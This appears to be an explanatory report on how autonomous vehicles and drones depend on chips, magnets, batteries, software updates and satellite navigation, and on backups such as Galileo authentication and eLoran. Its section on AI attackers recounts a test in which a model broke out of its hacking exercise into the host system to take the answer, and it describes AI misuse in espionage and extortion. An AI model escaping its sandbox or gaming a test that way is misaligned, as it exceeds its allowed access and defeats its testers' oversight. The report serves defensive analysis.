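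TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, but those wafers don't help much if they have to go to Taiwan for packaging, as many of the first ones did. Nexperia's European wafers also depended on packaging abroad. Carmakers would have to compete for the remaining capacity with data centre companies, which can pay far more per chip. Because Taiwan's factories also make chips for phones, servers and network equipment, a long stoppage could easily meet all three tests for a civilisational failure. A robotaxi company would struggle to replace broken servers as well as car computers.

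### What goes into a drone

Small drones have fewer parts than cars, but China supplies a larger share of them. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, estimates that China supplies about 80% of the world market for small multirotor drones and their parts (cited in Tollast (2025), in *Drones*). *The Drone Supply Chain War*, from CSIS, another American think tank, traces the materials further up the supply chain.

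| Stage | China's share | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Small multirotor drones and parts | About 80% of the world market | Atlantic Council, cited by Tollast |
| Strong magnets for motors | About 90% of world output | US Department of Commerce, cited by CSIS |
| Lithium processing | About two thirds | CSIS |
| Graphite for batteries | More than 70% | CSIS |
| Finished drones imported by Ukraine in 2022 | 97% | Customs data, cited by Snake Island Institute |

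The motors turn because current in copper coils pushes against permanent magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. Weaker magnets would make the motor heavier for the same thrust. Making the magnets involves mining the ore, separating the rare earths, turning them into metal, pressing and heating the powdered alloy into shape, and magnetising it. Mining outside China does not end the dependence on China, because the finishing steps are still largely done there. CSIS explains that environmental and capital costs drove these steps out of other countries about two decades ago.

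Each small motor contains 5–15 grams of magnet, so a drone with four motors contains 20–60 grams. Ukraine aimed to buy 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, which at that rate would need 90–270 tonnes of magnets. An electric car's motor often contains more than a kilogram, and 270 tonnes is enough for about 180,000 cars at 1.5 kilograms each. Drone makers need little compared with the car industry, but they compete with it for magnets, and a refused export licence can stop even a small order.

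Battery production is also concentrated in China. Many countries mine lithium, but China refines most of it and processes most of the graphite that holds the lithium when a cell is charged. It also makes more than three quarters of the world's lithium-ion cells, mostly for electric cars, according to the International Energy Agency. CSIS warns that even a modest export control could disrupt drone assembly within weeks. The timing would depend on how many cells each drone maker has in stock.

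The flight controller is a small circuit board that reads the motion sensors and adjusts the motors to keep the drone level. Chinese boards are widespread, but their chips may come from elsewhere. The European company STMicroelectronics designs one common processor, the STM32F405, which Ukraine's defence ministry has also found in Russian drones. Tollast notes that many chip data sheets do not name the country of manufacture, which makes it hard to calculate any country's share of flight controllers. Buyers who ask only where a board came from will not learn where its chips came from.

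### Skydio's batteries

In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American maker of small drones, which had sold some to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio depended on a Chinese supplier for its batteries. At the end of that month it told customers it would provide only one battery with each drone and did not expect new suppliers until the following spring. Tollast dates the withholding of batteries to December.

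Drones that customers already owned kept flying during the supply cut. But a new drone with one battery is much less useful than one with four, especially to police and rescue services on long searches. If a flight lasts 40 minutes and recharging takes 80, one battery keeps the drone in the air a third of the time, while three could keep it flying almost continuously.

Skydio's case shows that a purchase ban may do little to protect against a supply cut. A 2020 US law bars the military from buying drones that use Chinese flight controllers, radios, data transmission devices, cameras, gimbals (the mounts that steady cameras), ground control systems or operating software. The list covers items that might leak data or let somebody interfere with a drone, but not batteries or motors, so a drone could comply with the law and still depend on one Chinese battery supplier.

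### What Ukrainian producers report

The Snake Island Institute and a Ukrainian industry council polled 30 manufacturers, held 13 interviews of about an hour each, and compared the answers with customs and price data. They found that Ukraine now makes nearly every major component of its drones, but often by assembling imported parts. It doesn't produce magnets at industrial scale or any of the tiny components that sit on circuit boards. They also found that China has the most leverage over imports of lithium salts, neodymium magnets, navigation chips and thermal sensors.

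Part of the change since 2022 has been a move from buying finished drones to buying their parts. In 2023 Ukraine dropped import duties and value added tax on drones and components. Component imports grew from $3.2 million in the first half of that year to $14.4 million in the second, and domestic production overtook imports of finished drones. Ukrainian firms gained the ability to change a design in days and switch between suppliers of a motor or camera, but they needed Chinese magnets as much as before.

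Restrictions have reportedly tripled some prices overnight and stopped production lines. The effect on finished drones was smaller in at least one case. After the Chinese company DJI suspended sales to Ukraine and Russia in April 2022, the price of its Mavic 3 rose from about $2,600 to $2,900, or 12%. Buyers could still get the drone through unofficial sellers. It is harder for a factory to buy thousands of identical magnets that way every week.

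The poll covered only thirty companies in an industry with hundreds, and nearly a third of those polled made ground vehicles. The industry council also wants allies to invest in Ukrainian production, so it has reason to stress the shortages. The study's headline estimate that 99% of the drones Ukraine imported or made in 2022 were Chinese is also inconsistent with imports being 97% Chinese, since adding a few thousand Ukrainian drones can only lower the share.

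### Is the dependence nearly total?

CSIS writes that "every drone involved in the war in Ukraine depends on China". This is probably close to the truth if using a few grams of Chinese magnet counts as dependence. It is less true of the other materials CSIS lists. Japan and the United States are major producers of carbon fibre for airframes, and a handful of Western plants make the infrared detectors. Those plants take years to expand. China did not create that bottleneck, but it has also restricted exports of germanium, which is used in thermal sensors.

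Tollast gives the strongest evidence that alternatives to Chinese parts are growing. Several drones without such parts are already on sale, and Taiwan, Poland and others are developing production together. But the quantities are small. In July 2025, three leading American manufacturers could make a combined total of about 48,000 drones a year, and Taiwan expected to make 10,000 that year. At 200,000 drones a month, Ukraine would make as many as all of them in about nine days.

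Price is the other obstacle, as some non-Chinese components cost up to ten times as much as Chinese ones. The US Army's 2026 budget lists a set of six small drones, with a controller and goggles, at $34,846, or about $5,800 per drone, while some drones in Ukraine cost several hundred dollars. Larger orders should narrow the gap, but one American executive told Tollast that reaching the Ukrainian price without Chinese parts would take far more production.

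Market share understates the importance of the new suppliers, because a company with a working product can expand faster than one starting from nothing. They could already supply rescue services or a small army, but they could not replace China in a long war, and new magnet plants take years to build. Tollast thinks that Chinese restrictions may not threaten Ukraine's supply in the near term, but that NATO countries would struggle to replace components once shortages began.

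### Stocks, second sources and purchase bans

Stockpiles are the quickest defence. Since the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota has told its suppliers to hold several months' worth of chips. Bosch buys about €200 million of Nexperia products a year, so a three-month reserve would tie up €50 million. If storage and capital cost 10% of that each year, the reserve would cost €5 million a year. That is small compared with Honda's expected loss of about $1 billion, though Honda is a different company and such disruptions are rare.

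Cheap, standard parts are the best to store. A driving computer costs far more and may be out of date within a few years, and batteries lose capacity as they age. Magnets keep well if they stay dry. The 270 tonnes in the earlier example would cost $27 million at an assumed $100 a kilogram and take up about 36 cubic metres, the space of a small room. CSIS recommends such reserves, held by governments or groups of companies. But the reserves would need magnets in the right shapes, because a magnet for one motor rarely fits another.

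A second source takes longer to arrange than a stockpile but can outlast it. Because approving a new supplier can take up to a year, a company should do it before a crisis, then buy regularly so that the supplier keeps capacity available. The two sources also need to have separate suppliers themselves. Two motor makers in different countries still share a single point of failure if they buy magnets from the same factory. According to CSIS, the Pentagon still can't see many critical suppliers below its main contractors.

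Standard parts make it cheaper to have a second supplier. An engineer can choose a transistor that five companies make in the same size, or lay out a circuit board so that either of two chips fits. Ukrainian drone makers use modular designs so that they can substitute a different motor or camera when one is out of stock. This approach works poorly for driving computers because their software relies on the particular design of one chip.

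Purchase bans help new suppliers by guaranteeing them customers. Lithuania restricted Chinese drones in 2024, and the American military's "Blue List" names approved drones and parts that meet the 2020 law. In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission went further and stopped authorising new models of foreign-made drones and critical parts, including motors and batteries. Models it had already authorised stayed legal. In January 2026 it exempted until the start of 2027 products on the Blue List and those with enough American content.

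If a government bans an imported part before substitutes are ready, the country's buyers lose their supply just as they would in an export halt. Waivers avoid this, but a supplier has little reason to build a factory for substitutes if it expects the government to keep renewing them. A better waiver would cover a single part and expire when a substitute could realistically be ready. That might take a year for a simple diode and several years for magnets.

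## What AI adds to an attacker's abilities

An attacker who wants to disrupt autonomous vehicles can use AI to read documents and to write and run software. AI helps much less with tasks that need a transmitter, a ship or a person in the right place. How much it adds therefore depends on who the attacker is and which service they target.

### States, criminals and AI systems acting alone

The clearest public case of a state using AI this way is a spying campaign. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made a handful of key decisions. The AI also reported passwords that did not work and "secrets" that were already public,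 so the group still had to check its results.

AI has let one criminal carry out extortion that would normally take a team. In August 2025 Anthropic described someone who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and then demanded money to keep the data private.

The evidence of AI systems acting on their own comes mainly from tests. In an early test in 2024, OpenAI gave a model a hacking exercise whose target computer had failed to start. The model broke into the system running the exercise and took the answer from there. It was still trying to complete its task, but it went beyond the limits its testers intended. No public account describes an AI system deciding by itself to disrupt vehicles, power or satellites.

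Being able to work on many targets at once helps criminals more than states. Suppose each company an attacker tries has an independent 2% chance of being vulnerable:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If each attempted break-in has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who tries five targets has about a 10% chance of breaking into at least one, and an attacker who uses AI to try 100 has an 87% chance. A criminal who will take money from anyone benefits from the whole increase. A state that wants to stop one particular fleet still has a 2% chance, unless AI also makes it better at breaking into that fleet. But a state can combine hacking with jammers, ships and export bans, which criminal groups and AI systems normally can't use.

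### What gets cheaper and what stays hard

AI reduces the time and effort needed to find flaws in software, work on several targets in parallel and sift through public documents. Finding out which companies share a supplier might once have taken an outsider weeks of reading tenders, planning papers and annual reports. Defenders can also use AI this way to find dependencies their own staff have missed.

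| Service | What AI can make cheaper | What it leaves hard |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Finding flaws in receiver software | Getting a transmitter within range; reaching the satellites |
| Data links | Finding flaws in modems and network software | Jamming a link from a distance; disabling satellites in orbit |
| Fleet software | Finding flaws in servers and apps, at several operators at once | Getting past separate controls and the car's own safety checks |
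| Electric power | Finding flaws in office and control computers | Damaging equipment; overcoming crews who can switch it by hand |
| Supply of parts | Learning who supplies whom; breaking into company computers | Stopping many factories for months; imposing an export ban |

AI adds least to the jamming of satellite navigation. Jammers were already so cheap and simple that a New Jersey driver accidentally disrupted an airport system with one. AI adds more to attacks on software, and a flaw in receiver software could affect every receiver of the same model, wherever it is. Similarly, a jammer affects data links in one area, but a software flaw can affect a whole network's modems.

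Fleet software is the most exposed of the five because an intruder who gets into the right computer can reach everything in it. Waymo could park its San Francisco fleet with one instruction. An operator needs that ability but must also make sure that no single account can use it unchecked.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers had to quickly repair two critical flaws that together let an outsider run programs on a web server without logging in. According to OpenAI's account in *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), AI models found the flaws before attackers did. Wiz, a Google-owned security firm that helped disclose them, said AI had made it much easier to turn a decade-old bug into a working attack (Cross, 2026, *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*).

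Researchers normally keep such a discovery secret until a patch is ready, but this time the details leaked early. Security firms saw the first attempts to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches came out, and "mass activity" soon afterwards (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Many organisations, including the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, took their websites offline as a precaution.

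Many attempted break-ins fail because they reach servers that their owners have already repaired. WatchTowr, one of the firms that saw attempts, did not establish how many organisations the attackers had compromised (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). By late October there were no reports of successful mass break-ins. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because many servers still ran outdated versions and a careful intruder may go unnoticed for months. On 26 October researchers revealed another serious PHP bug, which did not get an emergency patch (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*).

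An operator of autonomous cars may use PHP for booking or customer service pages, but not to steer the cars. The case is more useful as a measure of speed. Website owners could shut down a server, install the patch and restart it within hours, which the owner of a thousand robotaxis or a remote substation usually can't do.

### Why mathematics matters for software updates

A car should accept a software update only if it carries a valid digital signature, a number that shows who issued the update. RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, can be shown with very small numbers. The carmaker publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. It calculates a "fingerprint" of the update, here 4, and signs it:

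signature = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16

Here "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. The car receives the update and the signature, and reverses the calculation with the public numbers:

16³ mod 33 = 4

The result matches the fingerprint that the car calculates from the update, so the car accepts the update. If somebody had changed the update, the two would almost certainly not match.

Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the secret number and sign anything. Real RSA keys use numbers with more than 600 digits, which nobody is publicly known to be able to split. Many newer products use elliptic curves, which rely on a different mathematical problem but also keep one number secret. If AI finds a fast way to solve either problem, an attacker could forge updates for every vehicle that relies on that kind of key. The signature would then be a single point of failure for the fleet, even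 if the carmaker kept its secret number safe.

A forged update would still have to reach the cars, usually through the maker's servers, which have their own protections. Even an update with a valid signature can be faulty, as the one CrowdStrike itself released in 2024 was.

Europe's Galileo satellite navigation system also uses signatures to authenticate its civilian signal, so a shortcut could let a spoofer produce false signals that pass the check. The spoofer would still need a transmitter within range.

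Post-quantum signatures, which should resist attacks by both ordinary and quantum computers, are harder to fit into a navigation signal. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, a US post-quantum standard, takes 2,420. Galileo has about 20 bits a second per satellite for authentication, so one satellite would need 26 seconds to send the elliptic-curve signature and 16 minutes to send the ML-DSA one. The extra two kilobytes make no difference to a car downloading hundreds of megabytes. A car is more likely to have a problem with an old key that is built into a chip and can't be changed.

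### What the agencies and laboratories say

Two separate discoveries became public in the same week, and early news reports often confused them. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack some lattice problems. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA and its companion encryption standard, ML-KEM. A panel of outside cryptographers concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack needs vastly more computation against the two standards than older methods that were already impractical. The panel expects the attack to improve.

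The American standards agency NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum cryptography standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said a practical version was "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer" (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

The other discovery concerns cryptography already in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The companies say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public is in no immediate danger. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first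 half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but said "there is no immediate threat". He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in a joint statement with two other agencies it said there was no immediate and widespread threat (The Rupture Brief, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*). Whitehouse's view suggests how both could be true, since an attack that only a government has the resources to carry out may threaten military secrets long before it threatens a robotaxi.

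Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are weak. The NSA told operators of sensitive networks to find and remove several methods, including some widely used to sign software. It did not say in its guidance that anyone has broken them (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). One cryptographer inferred from the list that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The security firm Bitsight read the same list as an inventory to check (*An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography*, 2026). From 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one of those curves, P-256, in the keys of companies that issue website certificates (Google, *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026).

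That decision fits the cryptographer's theory but doesn't prove it. Eamonn Postlethwaite of King's College London lists three possible explanations in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*: a new attack using ordinary computers, a more efficient attack using quantum computers, or better error correction for quantum computers. Only the first would work without a large quantum computer, and he says no public information shows which is right.

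Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. That keeps messages recorded now from being read later, but it doesn't prevent forged vehicle updates. Cars check updates using signatures, and most signatures and certificates have not moved to post-quantum methods. Once a car stops trusting an old key, an attacker can't use recorded data to forge an update under that key. Makers therefore need to replace their signing keys before an attack becomes practical, including in vehicles sold today, which may still be on the road in 15 years.

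Defenders can prepare without knowing which algorithm is weak. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises including the ability to change algorithms in the move to post-quantum methods. The CIRG panel also encourages combining methods that rest on different mathematics. A car that requires both an elliptic-curve signature and a post-quantum one stays protected if one of them fails.

### Has AI stopped any vehicles yet?

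The best-documented disruptions did not need AI. San Francisco's robotaxis stopped after a substation fire, and the Navy's drone boats stopped after a Starlink outage. SpaceX cut off Russia's drones on purpose, governments caused the chip shortage that closed Honda's plant in Mexico, and the interference near Schiphol was probably ordinary jamming. Investigators have not published a cause for the Wuhan disruption, but no public evidence points to an attack.

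There are counterexamples if the claim is that hackers have never caused such disruption:

| Case | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power companies, December 2015 | Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers after months inside the companies' networks | Crews restored power within hours, partly by switching equipment by hand |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of satellite modems failed, and about 5,800 German wind turbines lost remote monitoring | The turbines kept running, but many modems needed replacing |
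| Yandex Taxi, September 2022 | False orders sent dozens of taxis to one place in Moscow | The traffic jam cleared in under an hour |
| Jaguar Land Rover, from the end of August 2025 | A cyberattack stopped car production for about five weeks | A British monitoring group estimated the cost to the economy at £1.9 billion |

The taxi case is the most similar to an attack on a robotaxi fleet, but the drivers could see the jam and leave, whereas driverless cars might have waited for instructions. The Jaguar Land Rover case shows that stopping factories isn't always hard, since one intrusion can stop one company's plants for weeks. That is a much smaller disruption than cutting off the world's supply of magnets.

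None of the four has a publicly established link to AI. This is only weak evidence that AI played no part in the most recent one, because a flaw found by AI looks the same afterwards as one found by a person. The sceptics' better argument is that skilled hackers have been able to do this kind of damage for more than a decade and have rarely done it, so something other than a lack of ability must have held them back. States may fear retaliation, and criminals may find it easier to make money in other ways. AI doesn't remove either reason, but it gives the same ability to more people, some of whom may care less about the consequences.

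### Who gains more when equipment is slow to patch?

Defenders can use the same tools, and often start with advantages: they have the source code and can test their own systems openly. In an August 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that their cryptographic research also helps defenders, because finding weaknesses early gives them time to act. Both companies note that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too.

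A repair protects a vehicle only after somebody has installed it. Once a flaw is public, the exposure is roughly:

days exposed = days to install a repair − days to build an attack

An operator finishes in time if it can write, test and install a repair before an attacker can build the attack. Suppose AI cuts the time to build an attack from 30 days to 2, and the time to write a repair from 4 days to 1. Testing and installing the repair still takes 1 day for a web server, 21 days for a robotaxi fleet and 180 days for equipment at remote substations. All these numbers are invented.

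| Equipment | Days to repair, without and with AI | Days exposed, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | 5 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Robotaxi fleet | 25 and 22 | 0 and 20 |
| Remote substation equipment | 184 and 181 | 154 and 179 |

The robotaxi fleet, previously safe, is now exposed for nearly three weeks. The substation equipment, already exposed for five months, is exposed for another 25 days, an increase of only about a sixth. AI may also increase the number of attackers and of known flaws, which would make each day of exposure more dangerous. If defenders find a flaw first and keep it secret until everyone has installed the repair, none of the three is exposed, but the PHP leak shows that defenders can easily lose that head start.

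By this reasoning, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders where updates are slow to install, though quick installation may give defenders the larger gain. Fleet operators can shorten the 21 days by automating their tests, but skipping the staged release would bring back the risk that one bad update stops every car. They could use a faster process for urgent security repairs and install those on parked cars first.

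Faster patching can't adequately protect equipment that takes half a year to update. Owners can protect it better by keeping it off the public internet, limiting what each account can do and making sure crews can still operate it by hand, as crews did in Ukraine in 2015.

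## Backups for satellite position and time

Software repairs can't stop a jammer from drowning out a satellite signal. Users can make their receivers harder to jam or deceive, or get position and time from an independent source. Better receivers are usually the cheaper option, but only an independent source works once the satellite signals are gone.

Ground-based radio beacons, which work independently of GPS, limited disruption at two American airports in 2022 when crews switched to them. In January, a transmitter accidentally interfered with GPS around Denver for 33 hours, affecting aircraft as high as 36,000 feet. In October, aircraft near Dallas lost GPS for about 24 hours, and nobody found the source. Dallas closed a runway, but delays, diversions and cancellations did not rise measurably at either airport, according to The Space Review's *Staying on course*. Tartu airport in Estonia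 had no ground beacons, and in April 2024 its only international route stopped because of GPS interference.

The United States plans to retire many of its beacons but keep enough that no aircraft is more than 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) from an airport where it can land without GPS. According to The Space Review, small airports probably could not handle the traffic of a large one, especially if a solar storm disrupted a whole region.

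### Getting more from the same satellites

A second frequency helps against a jammer that covers only one, but extra constellations on the jammed frequency don't. GPS and Galileo both broadcast at 1,575 and 1,176 megahertz (MHz), and a jammer that covers both frequencies has to divide its power between them. But in April 2026, GPS satellites still marked their 1,176 MHz signal as unhealthy, so many receivers ignore it. OCX, the cancelled control system, was meant to support that signal fully. The interference at Denver affected the 1,575 MHz signal, and nobody has confirmed whether it also reached 1,176 MHz.

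Directional antennas reduce the jamming itself. The simplest design has two small antennas side by side and adds their signals together. A signal that reaches one antenna slightly before the other arrives out of step by:

phase difference in degrees = 360 × d × cos(e) / λ

Here d is the distance between the antennas, λ is the wavelength (19 centimetres for the main GPS signal), and e is the transmitter's angle above the horizon, measured along the line of the antennas. If d is half a wavelength, noise from a jammer on the horizon in that line reaches the two antennas 180 degrees out of step. The peaks at one antenna meet the troughs at the other, so the noise cancels when the receiver adds the two signals. The signal from a satellite directly overhead reaches both antennas in step, so it adds up. The receiver can cancel noise from other directions by adjusting the timing electronically. In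 general, four antennas can cancel up to three jammers, and seven can cancel up to six.

Radio power falls with the square of distance, so a jammer must be about 32 times closer (√1,000) to overcome an antenna array that weakens its signal a thousandfold. A jammer that can block an ordinary receiver from 32 kilometres away would have to come within about one kilometre.

An array can also help expose spoofing, because false signals from one transmitter all come from the same direction, while real satellites are spread across the sky. The array's main drawback for small vehicles is its size. Four antennas spaced 9.5 centimetres apart, plus the electronics, fit easily on a ship or lorry but take up much of a small drone. An array also loses any satellite that lies in the same direction as the jammer, and reflections from buildings can act like extra jammers.

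### How Galileo's authentication works

On 24 July 2025 Galileo became the first global system to offer civilian users a way to check that its navigation data are genuine. The service, OSNMA, works in four steps:

1. Galileo uses a secret key to calculate a short code, or tag, from a satellite's orbit and clock data. The satellites broadcast both the data and the tag.
2. The receiver stores them. It can't check the tag yet because it doesn't have the key.
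3. Thirty seconds later, the satellites broadcast the key, and Galileo stops using it for new tags.
4. The receiver calculates the tag for itself. If the two tags match, nobody has changed the data.

A forger without the key has to guess the 40-bit tag, and a guess has about a one in a trillion chance of being right.

The receiver also has to check that the key came from Galileo. The keys form a chain, in which a one-way calculation turns each key into the one released before it:

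earlier key = hash(later key)

Anyone can work backwards along the chain, but calculating the next key from the last one is practically impossible. The receiver works back to a "root key", which carries a digital signature like the one on a software update. This saves space because the satellites send the long signature only occasionally. Galileo's signature uses the elliptic curve P-256 (Simon, 2026, *OSNMA definition, status and future developments*), which Chrome will partly stop trusting in 2027. Tags and chained keys don't use the curve, so breaking it would expose the signature on the root key rather than every part of the scheme. Simon says a version designed to resist quantum computers is planned, but its specifications are not yet public.

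### Why the receiver needs another clock

Once a key is public, anyone can use it to make a valid tag for false data. The receiver must therefore reject any tag that arrives after its key's release, and it can't rely on satellite time to judge whether a tag is late. A spoofer could rebroadcast the real signals with a slowly growing delay until the receiver's satellite time was more than 30 seconds behind, then send forged data tagged with a key that was already public.

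Anderson, Lo and Walter (2024), in *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers*, prove that a receiver can prevent this with a separate clock that it checks over a two-way link, such as the internet. It sends a request to a trusted server and calculates:

largest possible lag = server's time on receipt − receiver's time on sending

If the receiver's clock reads 12:00:00 when it sends the request and the server's clock reads 12:00:04 when the request arrives, the receiver's clock is at most four seconds slow. An attacker who delays the request can make the receiver's clock look slower than it is but can't hide a real lag, because a message can't arrive before it was sent.

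If the receiver tolerates a lag of 15 seconds, half the key delay, and its cheap quartz clock loses up to 1.7 seconds a day, it can stay offline for (15 − 4) / 1.7 days, or about six days, after this check. Galileo also sends tags whose keys follow 330 seconds later. If the receiver uses those tags and tolerates a lag of 165 seconds, the same clock could go about three months between checks. That suits a ship better than a robotaxi, because a robotaxi is nearly always connected.

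### What authentication leaves open

Authentication exposes forged data, but a receiver also uses the signals' arrival times to calculate its position. If a spoofer records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it a microsecond late, the measured distance grows by 300 metres, even though the data is authentic. Fernandez-Hernandez (2025), in *Galileo OSNMA*, acknowledges that a position based on authentic data can still be false. Authentication tags make such replays harder, because a spoofer can't predict them and has to relay the signal as it arrives.

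Authentication doesn't protect against jamming, since a jammed receiver has no data to check. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection* states this and adds that the service helps detect spoofing but doesn't prevent it.

The service also takes time to start. A receiver that already has the current public key and root key gets its first authenticated position within 130 seconds in 95% of cases, according to the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025). Without the root key it takes up to 300 seconds. With neither key it can take six hours, because the satellites broadcast the public key only once every six hours, so a delivery drone on a 20-minute flight must download the keys before take-off. The European Union also limits the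 service to uses that don't affect human safety and doesn't certify receivers, so a carmaker can use it only as an extra check.

Galileo is testing a second service that also authenticates the signal's arrival time. It encrypts the pulse pattern on another frequency, so a spoofer can't generate the signal in advance. The receiver records the signal, then uses a key released later to unlock a downloaded copy of the pattern and measure when the real signal arrived. Because of this delay, a fast vehicle would get a spoofing warning late. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes the first tests in December 2025 and a plan to encrypt the signal on all but three satellites during 2026. Fernandez-Hernandez expects the first public service after 2027.

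GPS has no civilian equivalent of Galileo's authentication service, OSNMA. Galileo is also planned to broadcast authentication tags for GPS data (European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA*). An American advisory board has recommended a similar service for GPS receivers with an internet connection (RNT Foundation's *Galileo OSNMA Initial Service is now Operational!*, 2025). The US military's experimental satellite NTS-3 is testing Chimera, a method meant to authenticate both the data and the measured distance (AFRL's *Navigation Technology Satellite*). If the tests succeed, GPS satellites would still have to broadcast the new signal, and users would need compatible receivers.

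### Signals from lower orbits

Satellites in lower orbits can provide much stronger signals. *Measuring the Timing Accuracy of Satellite Time and Location (STL) Receivers*, by Johnson, Novick and Lombardi, describes a worldwide service from the company Satelles that uses the 66 Iridium communications satellites. These orbit at about 780 kilometres, roughly 1/26 the altitude of GPS satellites, so a signal sent straight down with the same power arrives about 670 times stronger.

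The best official measurements come from the EU's Joint Research Centre in Italy. *Assessing Alternative Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Technologies for Potential Deployment* (Bonenberg, Motella and Fortuny-Guasch, 2023) reports eight months of tests on satellite, radio and cable systems. Stationary Satelles receivers were accurate to about 17 metres outdoors and 15 metres indoors. Their time was accurate to within 145 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) outdoors and 340 indoors, well inside the 1,000-nanosecond error that a phone network can usually tolerate.

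The service is less suitable for moving vehicles. Often only one or two Iridium satellites are in view, so a receiver has to build up its position from measurements taken as they pass overhead. The researchers did not test it with a moving receiver. Companies such as Xona and TrustPoint propose dedicated navigation constellations in low orbit, which could give faster positions if enough of their satellites are in view.

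### eLoran, a strong signal from the ground

eLoran is a modern version of a radio navigation system from the Second World War. Its stations send pulses at 100 kilohertz, a frequency so low that the waves follow the curve of the Earth for hundreds of kilometres. One station can give the time to a receiver at a known place. With three or more, a receiver can also work out its position from the differences in arrival time. British lighthouse authorities have reported accuracy of about 10 metres near ports with local correction stations.

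The eLoran signal is hard to jam because its stations are powerful and an efficient antenna for its frequency, 100 kilohertz, is hundreds of metres tall, so a jammer in a car can't radiate much power. The British government called eLoran "jamming-proof", but RNT Foundation's *UK Armed Forces better protected with new jamming-proof navigation tech* (2026) calls that "a bit overstated" because any radio signal can be jammed. The foundation campaigns for such backups, so it had no obvious reason to play down eLoran.

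Coverage is currently eLoran's main weakness. Britain has one working station, at Anthorn in north-west England, which is enough for time but not position (ESA's *Final Presentation of UK Time Distribution (NAVISP EL3-017)*). The government plans six, each with a 1.1-megawatt transmitter. Inside GNSS's *UK Moving Ahead, Wants Input on eLoran Program* gives 2029 as the target for making all critical national infrastructure able to withstand a loss of satellite navigation. A May 2025 procurement notice estimated that the contract to build and run the system would last from April 2027 to the end of 2030 (Find a Tender, 2025). Starting in April 2027 would leave little time to meet the 2029 target.

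The armed forces want a version of eLoran they can transport. In May 2026 the defence ministry awarded a £6 million, two-year contract to develop a concept for one, according to ADS Advance's *MoD awards £6m eLoran concept contract to Team Elaris* (2026).

Receivers are another bottleneck, because a national backup that depends on one receiver maker has a single point of failure. When the government bought prototype timing receivers in January 2026, it found only one company developing a suitable system (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *eLoran Timing Receivers* (2026)).

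### Time and position from television towers

Television towers already broadcast strong signals from known places. The American broadcasters' association developed the Broadcast Positioning System, which adds the exact time and the antenna's location to the new digital TV signal. A receiver at a known position needs one tower to get the time, and four to find the time and an unknown position. Its developers expected the system to be accurate to 100 metres on average (Mondal, Weller and Matheny (2022), in *Broadcast Positioning System (BPS) Using ATSC 3.0*).

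Researchers have tested the Broadcast Positioning System (BPS), which uses TV signals, much more thoroughly for time than for position. For 22 days in September 2024, they compared the time from a Denver TV station with atomic clocks 30 and 106 kilometres away. *Time Transfer Performance of the Broadcast Positioning System™ (BPS™)*, by Mondal, Sherman and Howe, reports a daily variation of about 10 nanoseconds. TV Technology's *BPS Could Be NextGen TV's First Major Breakthrough* reports that a longer-running test also found errors within 10 nanoseconds, apart from one sudden shift of about 25. That shift is a fortieth of the error a phone network can usually tolerate.

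If all 1,600 full-power American stations joined, their signals would cover most of the continental United States, and a receiver in a typical place would pick up 17 towers. The trial paper lists only three stations in use, in Washington, Baltimore and Denver. Picking up many towers also doesn't guarantee an accurate position, because stations in one city often share a hill. Signals that all come from nearly the same direction are little help in working out the receiver's side-to-side position.

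### Time through optical fibre

Optical fibre can carry time between fixed places without any radio signal. Two clocks exchange messages, and the equipment compares the apparent travel times in each direction:

clock difference = (outward time − return time) / 2

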